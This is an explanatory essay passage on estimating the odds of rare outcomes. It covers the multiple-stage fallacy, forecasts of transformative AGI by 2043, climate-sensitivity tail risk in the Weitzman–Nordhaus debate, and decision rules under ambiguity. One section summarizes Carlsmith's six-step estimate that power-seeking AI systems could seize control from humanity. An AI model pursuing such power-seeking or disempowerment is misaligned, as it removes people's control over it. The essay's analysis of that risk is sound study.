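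Silver's estimate rose slowly. In late 2015, he wrote that Trump's odds were above zero but considerably less than 20%, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. The following spring, he wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small probability. People can use this method to make almost any event look improbable, including events that go on to happen.

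Arbital gives several reasons why the product tends to come out too low. People may forget to assume that the earlier stages succeeded. Even if they remember, they find it hard to revise their estimates as much as they would if they had seen those stages succeed. They may also list a stage that turns out to be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates during the fifth stage, so the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place.

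People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. In March 2016 the markets' 75% for Trump might have consisted of an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. A forecaster who had read about overconfidence would hesitate to say 90% about anything to do with Trump. Such caution is sensible for a single forecast, but in a chain, lowering the probability of each step makes the forecaster more certain that the final outcome won't happen. A motivated sceptic can push the number down further by adding steps.

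Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should reason this way and calls it "a doomed methodology". The multiplication rule is a theorem, and reactor engineers use it whenever they follow a path through an event tree. A chain gives the right answer if every step is necessary and every probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so his criticism has to be tested against each chain separately.

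### Whether the ten steps pass

The forum critic thought the case for under 1% was "unreasonably conjunctive", meaning it required too many things to go right together. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve quantities is above its average. Someone who required each of the five to be above its own average would get one in 32. The correct answer is one in two, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another.

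The cost of running AI could also fall far enough even if one of better algorithms, cheaper chips and cheaper electricity improved less than expected, since all three lower it. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't made this mistake, because their probabilities were conditional, and that some would have been far lower otherwise. The critic accepted in an edit that the paper discusses algorithms much more efficient than the brain and, by his account, gives a 20% chance to a thousandfold improvement on biology. He still found that range too cautious, since he believed that AI already beat biology by more than that at some tasks.

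His evidence was that computers recognise images about as well as people do on many tests. He argued that, by the paper's figures for synapses, copying the part of the brain that handles vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. He also calculated that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, should behave like a brain with about 1,000 nerve cells. Sanders rejected that conclusion and denied that AI would have to simulate nerve cells precisely. But if the brain is a poor guide to what AI needs, the lowest probability in the chain has much less support.

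The critic also described a route that avoids some of the steps. People can do research after about 20 years of experience. An AI that learned the same way but ran ten times as fast would need two years, and it could then speed up work on AI and later on robots. In that case, learning physical skills quickly wouldn't have to come first.

Sanders agreed that this was a possible route, even for swimming lessons. Elsewhere in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, his side's main reply is that nobody can count on an AGI to help build the equipment needed to create it. If training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations, people have to build the chips and power stations for that training with weaker tools. This is correct but covers only the chips for the initial training. An expensive AGI could still help with everything that has to happen afterwards,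 including making robots and lowering its own running costs.

An AGI that arrived in 2030 would have 13 years to improve factories before 2043, while one that arrived in 2040 would have three. A single probability for "the algorithms exist by 2043" mixes these cases. A better chain would estimate the later steps separately for early and late arrivals and then average the results.

Assuming the earlier steps succeed can raise some later probabilities and lower others. If running costs fell because the software became more efficient, the world would need fewer chips and power stations, so building enough of them should be easier. But governments are more likely to restrict an AI that can do nearly every job than a less capable one, so the 70% for avoiding derailment by regulation might be too high.

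### Carlsmith's six steps

The same method can produce a low estimate of danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that powerful AI that plans and pursues goals would become affordable, 80% that people would have good reasons to build and use it, and 40% that safe versions would be much harder to make than unsafe ones that looked just as attractive. He then gave a 65% chance that some unsafe systems would seize power on a damaging scale, 40% that this would grow until people had lost all control, and 95% that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%.

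According to the Alignment Newsletter, Carlsmith treated his result as a lower bound and would have added a couple of percentage points for disasters that didn't fit his six claims. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, states that he raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later. His six probabilities average about 61%. Raising that average to 68% is enough to double the result, so a small increase in each could account for the whole revision.

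The probabilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give their steps average 58%, almost the same as Carlsmith's, so most of the difference between his 5% and their 0.4% comes from the number of steps. If they had swapped numbers of steps but kept their own averages, Carlsmith would have got 0.7% and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders 3.8%. The two chains are about different events, so their results need not be similar. Still, it is uncomfortable that the number of steps, which is partly a matter of taste, matters more here than the probabilities assigned to them.

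Reviewers also objected to the direction of Carlsmith's list. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, praised the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* but thought 5% was much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected that Carlsmith had asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety.

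The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose safety requires five things to go right, and a cautious person gives each an 80% chance. The chance that all five go right is only 33%. If she treats any failure as a catastrophe, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 67%, even though she thought each thing would probably go right.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone lists ten independent routes to an event and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If they give each 1% instead, it is just under 10%. People who avoid extreme numbers will therefore find an event unlikely if they list its requirements and likely if they list its routes. Making both lists is an easy check, because if the two answers are far apart, at least one list is misleading.

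### A defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was the chain that the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman used to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he wasn't a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he chose the probability at which he would sign up.

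He also defends the method, arguing that people who estimate something large and uncertain in one step have little to base the number on. Listing the stages makes them think about each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take. This matters especially for AI, because someone who pictures a brilliant program may forget that robots and power stations have to be built.

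Two examples are also weak evidence that a method is doomed. Nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work, so only Silver's forecast has a result, and people remember it because it was a famous failure. A fair test would compare chains that forecasters published in advance, for many events, with forecasts the same people made in a single step. The forum critic asked Sanders for something like this, since Sanders had done well in forecasting contests. Sanders told readers not to put much weight on that record, which he attributed to common sense, time and luck.

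A chain of probabilities helps locate a disagreement. The critic thought about 50% was more appropriate for the assumption behind the brain comparison. Replacing the 16% for running costs with 50% raises the total from 0.4% to about 1.2%, so the two sides would nearly agree if that were their only dispute. The critic's view was much further from the paper's than that, so most of their disagreement had to be about other steps, or about whether those steps were necessary.

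### The steps three years later

AI has since beaten many forecasts. The gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the faster-than-expected progress in cybersecurity and ordinary computer tasks are reasons to raise the 60% estimate for algorithms. They are weaker evidence that AI could learn every job quickly, because computers can generate mathematics problems or programming exercises and often check the answers automatically. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than to driving in this respect, and Sanders never doubted that AI could learn such things fast.

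AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected in 2025. Customers evidently found some AI work worth its price, but they use it for tasks that AI already does well and cheaply. Transformative AGI must also be affordable for nearly all other tasks.

Success at mathematics gives even less information about robots, chip factories and power stations. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on them. Probabilities not listed in the table keep the paper's values.

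| Change to the paper's numbers | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Running costs at 80% | 2% |
| Running costs at 80%, algorithms and fast learning at 90% each | 7% |
| Running costs, algorithms and fast learning all certain | 10% |
| The same, with robots, chips and power also certain | 38% |

A reader who assumes that the software is solved and that running costs are no obstacle still gets only 10%. A much higher estimate requires arguing that cheap and very capable AI would also make the robots and factories arrive quickly. This is plausible if the AI comes early, since companies would have an enormous incentive to build and the AI could help them, but much less so if it comes in the last few years before 2043.

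The derailments have become slightly less likely because time has passed. By late 2026 about a sixth of the period was over, and no war, pandemic or depression had stopped AI development. If those dangers are spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all three in the remaining years is about 65%, compared with 60% for the whole period. This calculation fits regulation less well, because faster AI progress gives governments more reason to intervene.

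### Dates that mean different things

Other forecasters have given far earlier dates. Half of the people who answered AI Digest's survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That is at least as demanding as transformative AGI, so a difference in definition can't explain why they gave it an even chance by 2030 when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI 0.4% by 2043. The respondents were self-selected readers of an AI newsletter, but their forecasts of test scores for 2025 turned out fairly well, which is some evidence that they follow the subject closely.

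The AI sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study didn't expect AI to displace humans until 2450, while the worried group expected it by 2045, two years after the contest's deadline. Yet the sceptics gave AI a 90% chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically relevant *mental* work by 2100. That estimate is compatible with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 41% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if cheap robots and mass production have slightly less than an even chance of following in time.

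Looser definitions produce earlier dates even when forecasters agree about the technology. The 2022 tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and he could have said yes to a highly intelligent system that was expensive and unable to handle physical objects. The contest's rules would have excluded that system because of its cost and its inability to do physical work.

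Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate also depends heavily on timing. They give 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100, which implies an average chance of about 0.02% a year before 2043 and 0.9% a year after it, 45 times higher. If progress ran five years ahead of the schedule they had in mind, the right figure for 2043 would be the one they would have given for 2048, which could be several times 0.4%.

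## Climate catastrophe and decisions under untrusted probabilities

A government deciding now how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs either a probability it trusts or a way to choose without one. Economists have debated this problem most in relation to climate change. The central number is *climate sensitivity*, the average warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The best estimate is 3°C. Scientists know much less about the chance of 10°C, which would do far more damage.

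### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people today should give up so that people two centuries from now have one more unit. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little, so the answer depends on how poor the future might be. If C is future consumption as a share of today's, the extra unit is worth

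V = β × E[C^(−η)]

where E means the expected value, β is a discount for the delay, and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which he considers plausible, the unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved.

Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal curve. If economists know the curve's standard deviation, V is finite. In practice they have to estimate it from limited data, so they should average over many normal curves, some much wider than others. That average is a Student t curve, which has fat tails like those of market losses. Far out in the tail, the curve's height falls as a power of the distance from the centre, but the value of the extra unit rises exponentially.

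If the tail falls as the tenth power, an outcome 20 units below today's log consumption is about 1,000 times less likely than one 10 units below, but an extra unit of consumption is worth e^20, or about 485 million, times as much. Outcomes further out add even more to V, so V is infinite. Under a normal curve with a standard deviation of one, the same step would make the outcome about 10^65 times less likely, and V would stay finite. More data make the tail fall faster, but with any finite amount of data, the value of an extra unit eventually grows faster than the probability falls. Weitzman calls this the *dismal theorem* and proves it for almost any curve whose spread people have to learn from data.

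At 10 units down, consumption is a 22,000th of today's, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that far. He therefore adds a floor, the consumption level at which people die, and sets it according to how much people value survival. If they value it at 100 times their yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. The floor makes V finite, but a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it adds about 0.01 to V in the first case and 1 in the second, before discounting. Nobody knows which floor is right for a whole civilization.

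For the climate itself, Weitzman averaged 22 published studies and got about a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. He then allowed for carbon that warming releases from thawing soils. Without any feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.2°C. If feedbacks return a fraction g of each degree of warming, the total is

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

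Soil carbon adds an estimated 0.067 to g. That raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the result to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepts that rare events can matter greatly but doubts that they make the expected loss infinite. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he illustrates the difference with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might first ignore earthquakes with less than a 1% chance per year, then lower the cut-off to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing much, even rarer earthquakes have little effect on the policy. If the distance keeps growing,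 there is no best policy, as in the dismal theorem.

He finds that situation implausible partly because, without a floor, the formula would also require people to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10^-1,000,000. No argument about asteroids is reliable enough to support an overall probability that low, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number, because the formula requires the spending at any probability above zero.

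Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail has been, using economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the chance of consumption falling below a share c of its old level is proportional to c^a, then V is finite whenever a is greater than η. He estimated a at about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for those of more than 70%. Both estimates exceed 2, so on this evidence V is finite. His draft compares η with a + 1, which seems to confuse the cumulative curve with its density and makes the margin look wider than it is.

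However, Weitzman's power law applies to the *logarithm* of consumption, which gives a much fatter tail than any of these. National collapses can't show which tail is right for the whole planet, since a ruined country can still import food.

Nordhaus also argues that the possible warming has an upper limit. Ice cores covering 400,000 years show how closely carbon dioxide and temperature moved together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this link overstates how much warming the gas causes, and so gives an upper limit on climate sensitivity. He suggests cutting the distribution off at about 12°C, which would make the expected loss finite.

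In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) responds to an earlier version of these criticisms. He argues that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm by much, because economists have no evidence about damage at such temperatures. Suppose that warming of 2.5°C divides output by 1.02. If the 0.02 grows with the square of the warming, 10°C destroys 24% of output, but if it grows with the fourth power, 10°C destroys 84%. Both curves fit mild warming equally well. The ice-core argument for the limit might also be wrong, so the overall probability of more than 12°C isn't zero.

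The two men also disagree about how to combine the 22 studies. Nordhaus objects that averaging their upper limits discards information, because independent studies together should give a narrower range than a typical study alone. Weitzman replies that most climate scientists see the studies as different models, any of which might be right, rather than as repeated measurements. He adds that he would still be worried if the 5% figures shrank to 2%.

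For decisions, the most important objection is that the theorem doesn't include a policy. If nothing people do can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes add the same loss to every option and don't affect the choice between them. A government therefore needs to know how much each policy changes the risk. The theorem doesn't provide this information or justify unlimited spending, but it does show that the right amount to spend may depend on a part of the probability distribution for which there are almost no data.

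### Climate sensitivity in 2026

Scientists have narrowed the range since that debate. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. In the IPCC's 2021 report, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) gives a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Forster and colleagues can't rule out more than 5°C, and they have only medium confidence in that limit, compared with high confidence in the others. Another assessment, which the researchers summarized for Skeptical Science, puts the chance of more than 4.5°C at 6% to 18%.

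Newer estimates of climate sensitivity fall on both sides of 3°C. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026) finds a value below 3°C, using a statistical method that assumes feedbacks don't change as the Earth warms. According to justdean's *Climate Sensitivity*, James Hansen and colleagues estimated 4.8 ± 1.2°C in 2023, based mainly on evidence from the end of the last ice age.

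Researchers also disagree about how much the planet will have warmed when carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have finished warming. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.8°C, with a very likely range of 1.2°C to 2.4°C. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, raise the range to 1.9°C to 2.6°C because they think natural variability has hidden some of the warming. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, in *Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity and Recent Record-Breaking Warm Years*, include the record heat of 2023 and 2024 and still get about 1.8°C.

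None of this settles the chance of a climate sensitivity above 10°C. Suppose an analyst fits two curves to the logarithm of climate sensitivity, each with 90% of its area between 2°C and 5°C. A normal curve puts that chance at about one in 56,000, and a Student t curve with three degrees of freedom puts it at about one in 200.

Waiting for more observations may not help much if climate sensitivity is high. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulated future measurements and found that scientists could determine a low sensitivity by the end of the century, but couldn't estimate a high one efficiently even after 80 more years. The outlook for emissions has improved, however. IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* reports that the scenarios published in April 2026 drop the old high-emissions pathways as implausible. Lower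 emissions make extreme warming less likely whatever the sensitivity is.

### A safeguard that costs 1

A smaller choice makes it easier to compare ways of deciding. Suppose a safeguard would lower welfare by 1 unit but prevent a loss of 10,000 units. Because these figures measure welfare, they already include any dislike of large losses. In a model, the loss has a one-in-a-million chance. The expected loss is 0.01 units, which is less than the 1 unit given up for the safeguard, so the model's user should decline it.

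*Expected utility* theory says to choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. The user should apply it to the overall probability, so she buys if

[P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)] × 10,000 > 1

If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1% chance of disaster, the overall probability is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the model's estimate. The expected loss is 0.11, so she still declines.

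Critics object that the 1% is a guess. She can reply that she doesn't need an exact figure. She only has to judge whether the overall probability is above one in 10,000, the threshold above which buying is worthwhile. Here, that means a disaster chance of at least about 10% if the model is flawed. The acceptable-risk bound for the LHC works the same way.

People sometimes treat a guessed probability differently from a known one, though. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain that, because anyone who thinks red is less than 50% likely there must think black is more than 50% likely.

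### Choosing by the worst probability

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows for this preference. In *maxmin expected utility*, a person has a set of probability distributions, K, instead of a single one. She values each act a at its expected utility under the worst member of the set, and picks the act with the highest value:

V(a) = min over P in K of E_P[u(a)]

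If the user keeps the one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw but allows any chance of disaster given a flaw, the worst case is that a flaw makes disaster certain. The expected loss from declining is then about 10, so she buys. If she allows at most a 5% chance of disaster given a flaw, the worst-case expected loss is 0.51, so she declines. Her decision therefore depends on how wide a range of probabilities she allows. If she allowed any chance of disaster given a flaw, and also the possibility that the model is certainly flawed, she would pay almost 10,000.

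Defenders reply that the set shouldn't include every conceivable probability. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set represents a person's pattern of choices, so someone who isn't very cautious has a small set. This reply works well for describing how people choose, but it doesn't help an official who hasn't decided how cautious to be.

The rule's caution can also lead its user to reject a safeguard. Suppose someone suggests that the safeguard could itself cause the loss, with a probability anywhere from zero to one in 500. The worst expected loss from buying is now 21, compared with 10 from not buying, so the user declines because of one speculative risk. A milder rule takes a weighted average of each act's worst and best expected losses, though its user has to justify the weight instead of the set of probabilities. In the original example, where buying costs 1 for certain, she would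 buy if she gave the worst case more than about 10% of the weight.

Brian Hill offers a more systematic answer to the question of size. He ranks sets of probabilities by confidence, each set containing the one before it. A small set gives precise answers that people hold with little confidence, and a large one gives vague answers that they hold with more. The stakes of the choice determine which set to use:

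V(a) = min over P in K(stakes) of E_P[u(a)]

Suppose the user's smallest set contains only a probability of one in a million, the next extends up to 11 in a million, and the largest up to one in 1,000. For a safeguard costing 1 against a loss of 10,000, she might use the largest set and buy. For a safeguard costing 0.001 against a loss of 10, she might use the middle set and decline, although the ratio of cost to loss is the same.

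Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill have applied this approach to the IPCC's reports, which state confidence as well as probability. A gardener choosing plants could rely on the range up to 5°C, while a government planning for the survival of coastal cities would want more than medium confidence and so should consider higher values. Someone must still decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Hill and his colleagues see that as an advantage, because scientists can judge the confidence while elected officials decide how cautious to be.

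### Plans that reverse

Decision rules that use sets of probabilities can lead people to abandon their own plans. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Ticket A wins on black or yellow, so its chance of winning is exactly two in three. Ticket B wins on red or yellow, so its chance could be as low as one in three. A maxmin chooser takes A because its worst-case chance is higher.

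Someone now draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. Ticket A now wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls, so its chance of winning could be as low as zero. Ticket B wins if the ball is red, which still has at least a one in three chance. She would pay to swap A for B, and she could have predicted this before the draw. Both tickets would have won if the ball had been yellow, so nothing she learned should have made her regret choosing A.

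She could commit to her first plan, or allow in advance for her later change of mind. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that certain sets of probabilities never produce such reversals. But building such a set usually means adding distributions, which makes the person more cautious. The problem matters for a government that will revise its climate policy every few years, because it may start an expensive programme and predictably abandon it.

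### Charging for doubt

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that doesn't jump straight to the worst case. Under *smooth ambiguity aversion*, the person gives each possible model i a weight w, calculates the act's expected utility under each, and averages the results after passing them through a curve φ that penalizes bad ones:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ φ(Eᵢ[u(a)])

With an exponential curve of strength r, this is the same as comparing the cost of the safeguard with an adjusted loss of

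(1/r) × ln(Σ wᵢ e^(r × expected loss under model i))

In the example, the expected loss is 0.01 if the model is sound (weight 0.999) and 100 if it is flawed (weight 0.001). The user declines at r = 0.01, where the adjusted loss is 0.18, and buys at r = 0.05, where it is 2.8.

This rule requires the weights that she didn't trust, and critics say that anyone who has them should just use them to take an average. Its defenders treat r as a taste, like risk aversion, and say researchers can measure r by offering people bets on urns. Weitzman suggests that climate policy may not need r, because ordinary expected utility already produces great caution when the spread is unknown and the possible loss is unlimited.

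The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from one model and ask how badly things could go if it were somewhat wrong. Imagine an opponent who may replace the model's probabilities P with worse ones, Q, but has to pay more the further they are from P:

V(a) = min over Q of {E_Q[u(a)] + θ × Σ q ln(q/p)}

The sum is the *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and θ is the price of moving away. For the safeguard, the adjusted loss from declining works out as θ × ln(1 − p + p × e^(10,000/θ)), where p is one in a million:

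| Price of departing from the model (θ) | Probability the opponent chooses | Adjusted loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 0.29 | Decline |
| 1,000 | 1 in 46 | 22 | Buy |

Halving θ makes the adjusted loss about 74 times larger, so the choice of θ matters greatly. Hansen and Sargent recommend considering only alternatives that are hard to distinguish from the model using the available data. This works well for ordinary economic fluctuations, but for rare disasters the data exclude very few alternatives, as the rule of three shows.

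The penalty is also infinite for any event with zero probability under the model, so the rule ignores the event however low θ is. The user can avoid this by starting from her overall probability instead of the model's. If her overall probability is 11 in a million and θ = 2,000, the adjusted loss is 3.2, and she buys.

### Stress-testing the plan

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, put off the question of probabilities. In *robust decision making*, analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, and use them to improve it. They often measure failure by *regret*, which is how much worse the plan does in a scenario s than the best available plan b would:

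regret(a, s) = max over b of V(b, s) − V(a, s)

For the safeguard, a small version of the exercise varies the two guesses about the model. Each entry is the expected loss from declining:

| Chance that the model is flawed | 1% disaster if flawed | 10% disaster if flawed | Certain disaster if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 10 | 100 |

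Declining is the worse choice wherever the entry is above 1. The regret from buying is at most about 1, while the regret from declining reaches 99, so someone who wanted to minimize the largest regret would buy.

The analysts would also look for a third plan. Suppose a simpler safeguard costs 0.1 and prevents nine in ten disasters. Under the original guesses, its total expected cost is 0.111, almost the same as declining. If a flaw in those guesses means disaster is otherwise certain, the safeguard's expected cost is 1.1, compared with 10 for declining. The safeguard is a good choice for someone who believes the original guesses but isn't sure of them.

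The result depends on which scenarios the analysts include. If they removed the right-hand column and the bottom row, hardly anything would favour buying. If they added the case in which the model is certainly flawed and disaster certainly follows, the largest regret from declining would rise from 99 to 9,999. Lempert answers that the table shows what a person must believe for each plan to be a mistake, and that people can often agree on this before they agree on a probability. At the end, they still need to make a rough judgment about which cells are realistic.

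### Ignoring risks below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the opposite response, which is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. A person with threshold t chooses the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s), counting only outcomes s with P(s) ≥ t

One of his reasons is that people live only once, so they have no long run in which a one-in-a-trillion gamble would average out. The rule also stops anyone from extracting money with a story about an enormous but extremely unlikely disaster, as in the asteroid example.

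The 18th-century naturalist Georges-Louis Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Someone who uses that threshold ignores a risk of 11 in a million and declines the safeguard. Monton's threshold is far lower, around one in two quadrillion, so he would count the risk but still decline the safeguard, because the expected loss is only 0.11.

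The threshold changes the decision when the loss is larger. If the loss is a million, the expected loss is 11 and the safeguard is well worth buying, but a user with Buffon's threshold still ignores the risk. If 100 factories each face this risk independently, every owner declines the safeguard. A regulator responsible for all of them sees about a one-in-900 chance of at least one disaster, which is well above the threshold, and orders every factory to buy it. The same conflict arises when an owner ignores a small risk every year for a century, because the combined risk can exceed the threshold even though each year's risk is below it.

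Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also mean ignoring a serious risk if its outcomes are divided finely enough. A one-in-900 chance of disaster can be split by cause, place and date into many smaller chances, each of which may fall below the threshold. Defenders of the threshold can fix this by applying it to the total probability of any loss of at least a given size, and by judging a whole policy or lifetime instead of one choice at a time. This works, but fewer risks remain small enough to ignore as the grouping widens.

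Nordhaus's earthquake planners set the threshold in a more practical way, by lowering it until the best decision stops changing. For the loss of a million, lowering the threshold from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 brings the risk of 11 in a million into the calculation and changes the decision from declining to buying. Lowering it further doesn't change the decision, so one in 100,000 is low enough for this choice. But to find that out, the user had to estimate the probabilities that the rule was supposed to let her ignore.
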